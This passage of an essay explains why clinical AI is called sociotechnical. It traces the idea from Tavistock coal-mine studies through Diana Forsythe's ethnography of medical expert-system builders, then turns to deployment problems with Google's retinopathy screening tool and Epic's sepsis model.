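# Sociotechnical approaches to clinical AI and why technical researchers resist social science

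## What does it mean to call clinical AI sociotechnical?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, or older methods of artificial intelligence, to inform or carry out tasks in patient care. Some tools analyze images, such as IDx-DR, a system with US regulatory approval that checks pictures of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and recommends either a visit to a specialist or a later re-screening. Others use hospital records to estimate which patients are likely to get worse, and alert staff.

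A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, routines, institutions and rules through which it has its effects. For an alerting tool, that system includes the nurse who receives the alert, the doctor who has the authority to order treatment, and the hospital's rules about who may contact whom. It also includes the workflow, meaning the order in which staff do their tasks and who passes what to whom. Researchers who call clinical AI "sociotechnical", a term older than the software, agree that this whole arrangement deserves study but disagree about how tightly its parts are connected.

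### From coal mines to hospitals

The term comes from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which a group of therapists and researchers founded in London in 1946 to bring to industry the methods they had used with soldiers damaged by the war. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited the Yorkshire colliery where he had once worked and found an unusual way of working in a new seam. His colleague Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that small groups of men there swapped roles and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Output was high and absence low. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had broken the work into one-man, one-task jobs that supervisors struggled to coordinate. The regional coal board objected to any mention of the new seam because it feared that publicity would raise expectations it could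 not meet. The founding paper, Trist and Bamforth (1951), *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, therefore dealt with conventional longwall mining.

In a later study in the Durham coalfield, reported in *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team, rotated through the tasks and shared one pay packet equally. After an allowance for its poorer haulage, the conventional face produced 78% of its estimated potential, compared with 95% for the single team. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0% of their shifts, compared with 8.2% for the single team.

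Trist and colleagues thought this comparison of one face of each kind was enough to establish the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size. The single team had also chosen its own members and had a different pay scheme, so the division of tasks cannot explain the whole difference. A second comparison came closer to isolating its effect. Two adjacent teams in the same pit, both self-selected and under the same pay agreement, differed mainly in how freely the men moved between jobs. The team with freer movement extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal and had an absence rate of 8% against 10%, a much smaller gap than in the first comparison but in the same direction.

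Trist drew a general model from the mines, in which an organisation has two parts, people and equipment, and both its economic performance and its workers' satisfaction depend on how well the two fit. The movement called its goal "joint optimization". Mumford stresses in *Socio-Technical Design* that the movement's founders also wanted humane jobs and democracy at work for their own sake. Many companies tried the approach in the 1970s but few kept it, in Mumford's account because managers found bureaucracy safer.

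In the 1950s the Tavistock researchers found that a large teaching hospital had divided nursing into narrow tasks, much as industry had divided factory work. On one experimental ward, they tried to make a group of nurses responsible for a group of patients, and met resistance from doctors and administrators. Sociotechnical ideas took firmer hold decades later in health informatics, the study of information technology in health care. Georgiou and Whetton (2010), in *Broadening the Socio-Technical Horizons of Health Informatics*, trace their arrival to researchers who wanted to know why many early information systems had achieved so little. This question was narrower than the Tavistock researchers', since it concerned the system's success and not necessarily the quality of anyone's job. Health informatics also left behind much of the theory. *Conceptual Challenges for Advancing the Socio-Technical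 Underpinnings of Health Informatics* describes the field's understanding as fragmented, with attention still on technical performance and managerial outputs.

### The weak claim: context affects how well a tool works

Most people who call clinical AI sociotechnical mean only that the same tool can do more or less good depending on where and how staff use it. An invented example shows how large the difference can be, using three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

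Suppose a hospital runs an alerting tool on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have the condition. The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 40 of the 50 patients who are ill and misses 10. Of the 950 who are not ill, it wrongly flags 10%, which makes 95 false alerts. Staff therefore receive 135 alerts, 40 of them correct:

positive predictive value = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

A tool that sounds accurate is thus wrong about seven times in ten when it flags a patient. Healthy patients greatly outnumber ill ones, so a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. Positive predictive value changes with the share of patients who are ill, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports that IDx-DR, a real tool, had a sensitivity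 of 87%, a specificity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 73% in a group where 24% of patients had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a group where 5% had it, only about 31% of the tool's positive results would be correct.

The benefit also depends on the staff. This example assumes that an alert helps a patient only if someone acts on it in time, and that timely action always helps. With the same model, 36 patients would benefit on a ward where staff act in time on 90% of the correct alerts, but only 16 on a ward where they act in time on 40%. Even if the model caught all 50 ill patients, the slower ward would help only 20 of them. A developer who looked only at sensitivity would be working on a smaller problem for that ward than late or missing responses to alerts.

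McCradden and colleagues make the same point by analogy with drugs. A drug works only at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, for certain people, and clinical research has to find those conditions before a trial can confirm a benefit. They call the tool plus everything needed to use it well an "intervention ensemble". For Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, the ensemble included nurses who pressed care teams to respond.

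Anyone who accepts the weak claim has to treat accuracy and benefit as separate findings, each needing its own evidence. A good result in one hospital is a reason to test the tool in the next, but it doesn't guarantee the same result there. Researchers who accept the weak claim can still use ordinary scientific methods, such as listing the relevant features of a setting, measuring them and running trials. One such list is Sittig and Singh's framework, which *Sociotechnical Cross-Country Analysis of Contextual Factors That Impact Patients' Access* applies to online health records. Its eight dimensions include hardware, clinical content, people, workflow, outside regulation and monitoring of the system itself.

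### The strong claim: the technical and the social cannot be separated

Some scholars object even to a list of this kind because it treats the tool and its setting as separate things, each with its own properties, that are then combined. In *The Sociomateriality of Organizational Life*, Orlikowski (2009) borrows Introna's phrase to call the two "ontologically inseparable from the start". The claim is that they are inseparable in what they are, not just that they influence each other. Actor-network theory, one source of this view, holds that people and objects get their qualities only from their relations with others in practice.

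The founders of the sociotechnical school did not believe this. They wanted to optimise the social and technical systems jointly, which requires telling the two apart. Orlikowski therefore groups Trist and Bamforth with influences on an older style of research that treats people and technology as distinct. Barley's study of two hospitals that had installed CT scanners belongs to the same style. Radiologists and technicians at the two hospitals adapted to the same machines differently, and power shifted between the professions in contrasting ways. The weak claim is enough to account for these findings.

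The paper patient record is a better case for the strong claim. Doctors in the late nineteenth century kept casebooks that listed patients by date. Early in the twentieth century, American hospitals replaced these with one folder per patient. Berg argues in *Lessons from a Dinosaur* that this did far more than reorganize the notes. Many specialists could now treat one patient without speaking to each other, because each could find the others' entries. Hospitals built record rooms, and a new profession arose to run them and to chastise doctors whose notes were incomplete. The paperwork also constrained staff, since a nurse could not send off a medication order without a doctor's signature on the slip. For Berg, the new capacity to handle complicated care belonged to the paper and the staff together and cannot be divided between them.

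Anyone who accepts the strong claim can no longer sensibly ask how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the nurses. A trial that compares wards with and without a tool compares two ways of working, so "the effect of the tool" is at best shorthand. The invented example also looks suspect, because it kept the model fixed and varied the response as if the two were independent. Staff who see 95 false alerts for every 40 correct ones may well start to ignore alerts, in which case the model is part of the cause of the 40% response. Even sensitivity depends on human judgment. The figure for IDx-DR, for example, was measured against a reference standard that three expert readers set by majority vote.

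These are good observations, but they show only that the parts depend on each other, not that they are inseparable. A researcher can run the same software against a different panel of experts and see which figures change, or reduce the false alerts and see whether staff respond more often. Both experiments work only if one part can change while another stays the same. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst (2011), in *Studying technology use as social practice*, take a position in between. They hold that nobody can meaningfully study a technology in isolation from the situation of its use, but they still give experiments an important place. The strong claim also has a practical drawback. Coiera, in *Putting the technical back into socio-technical systems research*, complains that sociotechnical analysis must help people build better systems if it is to be more than a means of criticism, and a theory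 that rules out studying a system's parts separately makes that harder. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool needs only the weak claim, though the strong one is still useful as a warning that the staff and the work itself may change once the tool arrives.

### Kinds of non-technical input

People can agree that context matters without agreeing on who should study it. Development teams often have some contact with the world outside computer science. The main kinds of contact help answer different questions, though it is easy to count any of them as attention to the social side.

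| Input | Question it answers | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' advice | Is this prediction medically sensible and worth having? | Habits clinicians no longer notice, and the work of other staff |
| Usability testing | Can a person operate the software without trouble? | Whether that person has the time or authority to act on it |
| Ethics review | Does the project treat the people it affects acceptably? | How the work gets done from day to day |
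| Implementation research | What helps or hinders adoption? | Whether adoption is a good idea |
| Social science input | What do people here do with the tool, and what do they take for granted? | How large an effect the tool has on patients |

Social science input means findings or participation from sociology, anthropology and related fields. Its characteristic method is ethnography, which combines prolonged observation and interviews in the setting with systematic analysis of what people do. Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst describe a study by Hartswood and Procter of six British breast screening centres that all used the same software for registering and recalling patients. Staff wrote notes by hand on the paper report forms. The observers concluded that these notes supplemented the official checks and helped to keep the whole process safe, although a software designer might see them as a failure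 to use the system properly. A usability test of the software would probably not have examined the paper forms.

Ethnographic research on electronic patient records was rare when Greenhalgh and Swinglehurst reviewed the field. They found 12 purely ethnographic studies and 23 more with an ethnographic element, whereas earlier systematic reviews had covered more than 2,000 experimental and quasi-experimental studies. Ethnography has limits, since a close account of six centres explains how people work there but doesn't estimate how many patients are better off.

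Clinicians are the most natural outside experts for developers to consult, but developers sometimes ask them only narrow questions. McCradden and colleagues observe that "clinical relevance" is often judged by whether the model is accurate on a problem clinicians feel is important. A doctor can answer that without knowing what happens to an alert after it reaches the nurses' desk.

Usability testing has a narrower focus than the sociotechnical approach. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* reproduces a scheme by Coiera with four nested layers: the algorithm, the computer program, a person's interaction with the computer, and the sociotechnical system. Usability belongs to the third layer. The distinction is less clear in practice, and *Digitally enabled patients, professionals and providers* gives usability testing as an example of the sociotechnical approach itself.

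"Ethics" can refer to the work of a research ethics committee, which decides whether a study protects its participants, or to the wider field of AI ethics, which covers the technology's social and moral consequences. This wider field is closer to social science, but it does not necessarily involve social scientists. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, a workbook for the British public sector, call for collaboration between data scientists, product managers, data engineers, domain experts and delivery managers. A sociologist could perhaps count as a domain expert, but the list does not require one.

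Implementation research is the hardest to tell apart from social science because it often uses the same interviews and some of the same theory. Its usual question is what helps or hinders the use of a tool, as in *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*. The word "barrier" implies that the goal is to get the tool used. An ethnographer can study the same department and ask instead who gains from the tool, whose work it adds to, or whether the staff who resist it have a point. Some implementation researchers ask these things too, so the difference lies more in the question than in the researcher's profession.

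### Three separate claims

Arguments for a sociotechnical approach to clinical AI tend to conflate three claims: that context matters, that social scientists are needed to understand it, and that involving them improves care. The mining studies show that one of these claims can be true without the others.

It is fairly clear that context mattered in the pits, because output and absence differed even with the same cutting technology. It is less clear that anyone needed social scientists to see this. The miners had devised the team system themselves, from older customs, before any researcher came. On the other hand, the managers of the conventional face thought it "very normal and well established", although the researchers found that the men there spent 32% of their time on work outside the main tasks. The managers at first tried to explain the results away as a special case, and accepted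 them only later. As for improvement, the researchers reported to the National Coal Board in 1958. By Trist's account, the Board did not dispute the findings but did not act on them, because it had other priorities.

A hospital might accept that context matters but ask an experienced ward nurse, rather than an anthropologist, to explain it. Or it might bring in the anthropologist, get an accurate description of the ward, and leave the tool and the staffing unchanged. A study would have to compare what social scientists find with what clinicians, engineers and implementation researchers find without them to show that social scientists are needed, and it would have to compare patient outcomes to show that care improves.

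## What happened when an anthropologist joined early medical AI projects?

Diana Forsythe was an American anthropologist who spent about ten years, until her death in 1997, studying and working with people who built AI systems, many of them for medicine. Both her parents were pioneers of computer science, according to *Diana Forsythe*, a Quaker memorial notice in Western Friend. She observed the builders at work and also helped one team design a program, so her writing bears on both what an anthropologist notices that engineers and doctors miss and whether noticing it changes the product.

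The people the anthropologist studied built expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules and apply them to new cases. A hypothetical rule is "if a headache throbs and comes with nausea, consider migraine." In *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay on the history of computing, Roy describes how a "knowledge engineer", usually a graduate student, sat down with an expert and slowly turned the expert's reasoning into simple rules. Many of these systems performed very well technically, but their intended users resisted them.

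### What the builders counted as work and knowledge

In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports that builders of expert systems counted solving technical problems and writing programs as "work", but excluded much of the talking, meeting and corresponding that filled their days. They were just as selective when they studied the experts whose work their systems would imitate. An engineer who does not think of a quick call to a colleague as part of the job is unlikely to ask a doctor about such calls, and the system's rules will then leave out whatever the doctor learns from them.

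Forsythe used this to explain why systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", the builders' phrase for doing well on cases the rules covered and failing abruptly just beyond them. The builders considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought it also came from their tacit assumptions about what to record. Her explanation is plausible, but fieldwork alone cannot establish how much of the problem it accounts for. A system may also fail outside its rules because nobody had time to write more of them. To separate the two causes, someone would have to build two systems for the same task, one from interviews and one from interviews plus observation, and compare where they fail.

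The builders also thought it fairly obvious what knowledge was. According to Roy's summary of her findings, they believed that experts had it and novices lacked it, that it sat in the expert's head, and that it consisted of formal rules that held everywhere. Social scientists, in her comparison, find knowledge hard to define. They think that much of it is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to state it, and that some of it belongs to an organisation rather than to any one member. So the two groups did research differently. The builders relied on interviews, often with a single expert who stood for a whole specialty, while an anthropologist would also watch the expert at work and compare what happened with what the expert had said.

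### The migraine project

Forsythe tried the alternative at the University of Pittsburgh, where she joined a team of computer scientists, a learning researcher and a neurologist to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. Buchanan, Moore and colleagues (1995) describe the need for it in *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients*. In one earlier study of 21 consultations, doctors asked 91% of the 771 questions. Treatment also takes persistence, because about half of migraine patients do not get enough relief from the first regimen, and finding the right drug and dose may require many visits. The team could not give doctors more time, so it looked for another way to give patients explanations.

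The researchers spent 70 hours watching consultations at seven neurology-related sites in the Pittsburgh area. They observed 78 patients, 29 of whom had headaches, and 22 doctors, medical students and other staff. They tape-recorded 36 of the visits. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine, eight women and four men, away from the clinic to learn about needs that patients might not mention to a doctor. They used the visits and interviews to compile a list of 166 things that people with migraine had wanted to know.

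The team had expected patients to want textbook information about the physiology of migraine and about the drugs and their side effects, and the neurologists had told them the same. Patients most wanted to know whether they had something serious, such as a stroke or a brain tumour. Next they wanted to make sense of the headaches in terms of their own bodies and lives, then to know what they would have to do and how it would affect their work or their driving, and then why this was happening to them. They were least interested in what a migraine is and how the drugs work. Several interviewees said the pain of a severe attack could make them think it would kill them, even though they had survived every previous one. Patients tended not to raise this fear with their doctors.

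The team and the neurologists had also expected patients to know little about migraine, but patients typically knew a great deal. Their knowledge came from experience and concerned their own condition, whereas doctors had learned general facts in training. Many patients needed help applying those general facts to their own lives.

The ranking of concerns was a hypothesis, as the team said, and it came from a small number of people in one city. Some patients see a neurologist only after other treatment has failed, and they may worry more than most. The finding that the neurologists had misjudged what patients wanted is firmer, partly because a neurologist co-wrote the paper. It is less certain that only an anthropologist could have discovered this. Buchanan and colleagues mention that an earlier publication had noted a similar fear, and a nurse or a psychologist could perhaps have brought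 it out in interviews. Even so, the team's plans had not taken this fear into account until the fieldwork.

### What changed in the program

Before seeing the doctor, patients answered about 50 questions on a screen, and the program printed a summary for the doctor. After the visit, a staff member entered the diagnosis and prescription, and the patient read an information sheet on the screen. Patients could click a highlighted word to open a menu of further questions. The fieldwork influenced several parts of this design.

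| What the fieldwork showed | What the team built |
|---|---|
| Patients feared a tumour or stroke but often did not say so | Reassurance about both for every user, placed before the instructions on treatment |
| Patients already knew a lot about their own migraines | A program that answers questions, instead of the conventional tutoring program first planned |
| Patients cared most about what applied to them | Text that refers to the patient's own symptoms, family history and prescriptions |
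| Patients did not use doctors' terms such as "prophylactic" | Everyday language, and menus that include questions patients had actually raised |

The team had observed the visit of a woman called Camphor (a pseudonym). Her sheet opened with the diagnosis and the symptoms that matched it, and mentioned that her father, brother and daughter had similar headaches. The second paragraph said that patients sometimes worry about tumours and strokes, and continued, "Do not worry. You were diagnosed as suffering from migraine." It then cited her normal physical examination as evidence that more serious causes were very unlikely.

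The program composed this text to meet goals such as easing the patient's fear that migraine would last forever. It searched a library of explanation strategies for those that suited the patient and chose the shortest for the information sheet. Camphor's sheet said that migraine often gets better as women age, especially after menopause. If she then clicked on "Will I have migraine my whole life?", the program checked what it had already displayed and chose a longer strategy. The new answer referred back to the earlier one and added that attacks often become less frequent with age in both men and women.

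Some of the strategies came from explanations the fieldworkers had heard doctors give, and others came from the team's physicians, the fieldworkers themselves and books for lay readers. The techniques for planning text and handling follow-up questions came largely from Moore's earlier research in computational linguistics. The fieldwork therefore shaped much of what the program explained, but had less influence on how it generated the explanations.

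### What patients thought of it

Buchanan and colleagues tried the program with 16 people who had headaches, three of whom also saw a neurologist as part of the study. All 16 liked using the part that gave explanations, and 15 said the information was useful. Only nine thought it would help them manage their headaches better, and eight found something confusing or inappropriate. Six said the program's questions left out something about their headaches that their doctor needed to know.

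The main criticism was that the program lacked information about the particular drugs people were taking. This is closer to what the neurologists had predicted than to the top-ranked fears, although patients may well become more interested in their drugs after being reassured about tumours.

These results are weak evidence that the program was good and no evidence that the fieldwork improved it. An interviewer sat beside each person during the session and asked for opinions afterwards, which may have encouraged polite answers. The team did not compare the program with a printed leaflet or with a version designed without fieldwork. It also did not measure whether anyone had fewer headaches or missed less work, and it acknowledged that it had not yet demonstrated improved outcomes. No later trial seems to have done so.

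### The assumptions that stayed

Forsythe's *Using Ethnography in the Design of an Explanation System* makes the case for ethnography, which she credits with helping the project team rethink its design assumptions, investigate information needs and develop explanations. Her essay *New Bottles, Old Wine*, which appears in the posthumous collection *Studying Those Who Study Us*, is more critical. It argues that hidden cultural assumptions entered the system despite the fieldwork, and that a program intended to give patients more power might instead strengthen the doctor's position.

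Much in the team's own paper supports her. The team said it was not trying to change how doctors behaved. The program's medical knowledge came from its medical expert, textbooks and literature written for patients. One of its possible goals was to "make the hearer believe that the diagnosis is migraine". Patients could ask only the questions on the menus, and none of those in the published examples raises the possibility that the doctor is wrong. Yet Buchanan and colleagues describe migraine as difficult to diagnose, with no laboratory test to distinguish it from several other kinds of headache. A patient who had a normal examination but was wrongly diagnosed with migraine would presumably have received the same advice not to worry.

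The designers had reasons for these choices. No software of the time could interpret every question a patient might type, so it was sensible to offer a menu of questions the program could answer. Reassurance is valuable when the diagnosis is right, and it might have spared some patients expensive scans that doctors often considered unnecessary. But reassuring everyone depended on a judgement about how far to trust the doctor, and the team did not revisit that judgement after asking patients what they wanted to know. A design team can use social science to make a product suit its users better without reconsidering whose aims the product serves.

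### Blaming users and borrowing methods

Developers of medical systems had long complained that clinicians did not accept their products. In "Blaming the User in Medical Informatics", another essay in the collection, Forsythe charges that developers blamed the users when much of the fault lay in their own way of working. She says they treated design as a technical matter and did not find out what users needed. The migraine paper, which she co-wrote, makes the same point more mildly. Designers often rely on tacit assumptions about what users need to know and present information in terms that make sense to themselves. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that both habits "may contribute" to low acceptance.

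The milder version is easier to defend. One team made such a mistake in the migraine project, which suggests that other teams made similar ones, but this doesn't show that clinicians rejected other systems because of them. Clinicians might also reject a program because it is slow, because it makes them enter the same data twice, or because they don't want a computer to question their judgement. Only the last reason is a fault in the clinician's attitude, and even then the clinician may be right.

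By the late 1990s companies and research laboratories were hiring anthropologists, and a growing number of people without the training were borrowing their methods. Forsythe (1999), in *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense*, objects to six misconceptions about ethnography that she had met among scientists:

1. Anyone can do ethnography, because it takes only common sense. She replies that its purpose is to question what common sense takes for granted.
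2. Insiders are well qualified to study their own workplace. She thinks they tend to overlook what their colleagues overlook, and prefers an outsider with long experience of the place.
3. Ethnography has no fixed study design, so anything goes. In her view, fieldworkers need systematic methods even though they adjust their plans as they learn.
4. Fieldwork means chatting with people and reporting what they say. For her, what people say is material to analyse, not a finding.
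5. To find out what people do, it is enough to ask them. She considers people's descriptions of their own behaviour an unreliable guide to it.
6. Patterns of behaviour are there for anyone who looks and listens. She holds that the observer has to work them out through analysis.

The migraine project shows the danger of relying on insiders. Neurologists who regularly saw headache patients were confident but wrong when they told the team what those patients wanted to know. A team that consulted only clinicians would have built a program around their answer.

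It is harder to say whether computer scientists can learn to avoid these mistakes themselves. Forsythe warned that ethnography by untrained people was likely to be superficial and unreliable. Simonsen and Kensing (1997) had a more encouraging experience. They were computer scientists who used an ethnographic approach in their own design projects and taught the techniques to their students. They were answering other critics, not Forsythe, but their example counts against any rule that only anthropologists can do this work.

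Bossen's *Ethnography in design* describes a computer firm with little experience of hospitals that began developing hospital software in 2001. The firm took a shortcut by applying only selected parts of Contextual Design, an easy-to-use ethnographic toolkit. Forsythe had worried about this kind of borrowing, although a firm that would otherwise have done no fieldwork may still learn something from a toolkit.

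Forsythe was also defending her own profession's expertise, and she chose the cases that supported her argument. A fairer test would compare what trained and untrained observers each missed on the same ward.

### Was she fair to the engineers?

James Fleck published a response, *Knowing Engineers?*, to her essay on the builders' idea of knowledge. The dispute was over whether she had described the engineers fairly or judged them by the standards of her own discipline. Her reply, *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology* (STS is science and technology studies), defended the anthropological approach against what she saw as a misunderstanding of it. AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a reader's summary of the collection, concludes from the exchange that she was "an unabashedly critical scholar".

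In the engineers' defense, a person can treat knowledge as a set of rules to build a program without believing that rules are all there is to knowledge. But the simplification still affects the program. If the migraine team had kept its original plan, patients would have received a lesson in physiology, whatever the engineers thought about knowledge.

Roy raises a different objection, that Forsythe's informants did not represent AI as a whole. Other AI researchers had thought about the same problem. In 1993 Davis and colleagues argued that any way of representing knowledge in a computer is a stand-in for the real thing, and that it commits the builder to certain views about what exists and how to reason. Roy suspects that the engineers thought of knowledge as rules because their software accepted only rules. If so, better software might have widened their view without help from social science.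 He still agrees with Forsythe that extracting knowledge from an expert leaves things out and distorts what remains.

AI laboratories also differ in their aims. In a later study of two academic AI labs, Hoffman describes a lasting tension between research meant to explain intelligence and research meant to produce useful technology. Researchers trying to explain intelligence might have more reason to worry about what knowledge is than the builders of a medical expert system.

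Forsythe visited several laboratories over a number of years, so her work can show that some builders held these assumptions and how the assumptions influenced their methods, but not how common they were. The migraine paper is in one respect better evidence than her essays, because in it computer scientists and a neurologist describe their own mistaken expectations. The essays are also about a kind of AI that depended on interviewing experts. Her criticisms of those interviews do not apply directly to machine learning systems, which learn mostly from data, and recent interviews with computer scientists are a better guide to how they think now. Her point about misjudging users applies to any technique, since a team can train a very accurate model to answer a question that no patient or nurse has.

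### How medical informatics received her work

Medical informatics researchers published and cited her work. *An Anthropologist's Viewpoint* (1998), her commentary on the use of nursing vocabularies in computer systems, appeared in the field's main American journal after her death. One digital library lists 128 works that cite her 1999 paper on ethnography. They include articles in leading medical informatics journals and a 2025 study of what radiologists need from AI. Many of the others have no connection to medicine and cover subjects from management accounting to records offices in Finnish municipalities. The paper reached researchers in many fields, but these citations don't show that it changed how they designed anything.

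Forsythe had mixed feelings about the spread of ethnography. In her paper on common sense, published in 1999, two years after her death, she wrote that computer scientists had once seen the method as an experiment but now treated it as an established skill in technology design. Yet she subtitled another essay "Medical Informatics Appropriates Ethnography" and complained that many who took up the method did not recognise how much expertise it required.

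## Why do accurate models disappoint in clinics?

Most clinical AI now learns from data rather than following experts' rules, but developers still produce tools that fit badly with the work around them. In *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026) set out to list the ways this happens. They call each one a "sociotechnical challenge", a mismatch between a tool and the way care staff work that appears once staff use the tool regularly.

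Between December 2022 and May 2023, Reinmund spent over 100 hours observing a social welfare organisation in England as it introduced a machine learning tool to help prevent falls among older people. The team also held 53 interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and administrators. It then reviewed 22 published studies that had followed similar tools over time, and ran five workshops in which 15 health and social care practitioners discussed when each challenge was most likely to arise. From this work, the team listed eleven challenges.

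| Stage of care | Challenge | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | Data arrive in a different form or unit from the one the model expects |
| Gathering data | Poor environmental conditions | Something in the workplace, such as the lighting, spoils the data |
| Gathering data | Data restrictions | Law, ethics or the organisation keeps useful data out of reach |
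| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff know relevant things that the model leaves out |
| Interpreting the output | Mismatched objectives | The model predicts something other than what staff have to decide |
| Interpreting the output | Decision point disconnect | The output does not reach the person making the decision |
| Starting an action | Insufficient causal information | Staff want to know what would help, but the model only estimates risk |
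| Starting an action | Value conflicts | The tool exposes disagreements about the organisation's values |
| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | The tool changes who talks to whom |
| Several stages | Limited understanding | Staff cannot tell how the tool reached its output |
| Several stages | Additional labour | Someone has to do new work, such as entering data |

One hospital's data became inconsistent while it was introducing a system to warn staff about deteriorating patients. The hospital changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, so the results no longer matched the scale the model had learned. Another problem arose at the next stage, interpretation, in an emergency department where software produced medical histories for doctors. The doctors rarely saw these because the nurses were too busy to print and deliver them.

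The falls project itself had trouble turning predictions into action. People there tried to decide which services to offer by looking at which factors had counted most in a prediction. But a factor such as age can predict falls without being something a care worker can change. Limited understanding can cause trouble at any stage. For example, radiologists struggled to decide what to make of it when a tool's output differed from their own judgment, because the screen gave them little information about why.

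The list gives the problems useful names, but it does not show how common each one is or how much harm it does. It also uses the word "sociotechnical" broadly. A data scientist would describe the troponin problem as a change in the input data and the falls problem as a confusion of prediction with causation, and could spot both without a sociologist's help. Four well-known cases make it easier to judge how much of the trouble is social.

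### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google had a deep learning system that could identify signs of the disease with over 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

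*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the system. The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months, interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. A separate study of the system's accuracy ran at the same time.

The main problem was that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a certain standard, in order to protect its accuracy, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the picture showed a healthy eye. The tool also needed to upload each image, and some clinics had slow internet connections.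 One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

Several nurses also told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings of the images. "They don't believe us," one said. These nurses hoped to use the tool's results to prove themselves right, which accuracy tests would not have revealed. A nurse could therefore find the software a nuisance at one moment and a support for her professional standing at another.

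The team changed its procedure because of what it observed. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), by Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, reports that eye specialists began to review the unreadable images alongside the patients' records, so patients no longer automatically had to travel because of a bad photograph. The team did not measure how many journeys this saved.

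The tool was accurate in Thai clinics as well as in the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The tool detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs.

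Google's partners have since used the tool on a much larger scale. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated it after about 600,000 screenings in Tamil Nadu. American ophthalmologists graded a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. Among the images it could read, the tool had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for the two most serious stages of the disease. It underestimated the severity in four patients with these stages but still referred all four.

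Rejected images remained a problem. The tool could not grade 947 of the 4,537 images for retinopathy (20.9%), whereas the ophthalmologists could not grade 596 (13.1%). The ophthalmologists could therefore read at least 351 of the images the tool rejected, more than a third of them. Patients over 60 were about twice as likely as younger patients to have an unreadable image. Brant and colleagues point out that hospitals could adjust the tool's standard for image quality, but to accept more images, the tool would have to grade worse ones.

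The tool's most visible fault in 2020 persisted in India, but it did not make the tool a failure. In 2025 The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* reported plans for about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years. Separate 2026 research on AI-supported eye screening, announced by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, found that patients were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up appointments.

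### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

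The standard measure of such a model is the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

They also counted what would happen if the hospital sent an alert whenever the score reached 6. The model would raise an alert in 6,971 stays and miss 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so:

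sepsis cases caught = 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

positive predictive value = 843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%

Staff had already promptly treated most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two sets of results. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to recognise sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. When the Michigan team excluded scores from after the clinician intervened, much of the apparent accuracy disappeared. Epic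 disputed the study, as Jercich (2021) reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, which he thought had little clinical meaning.

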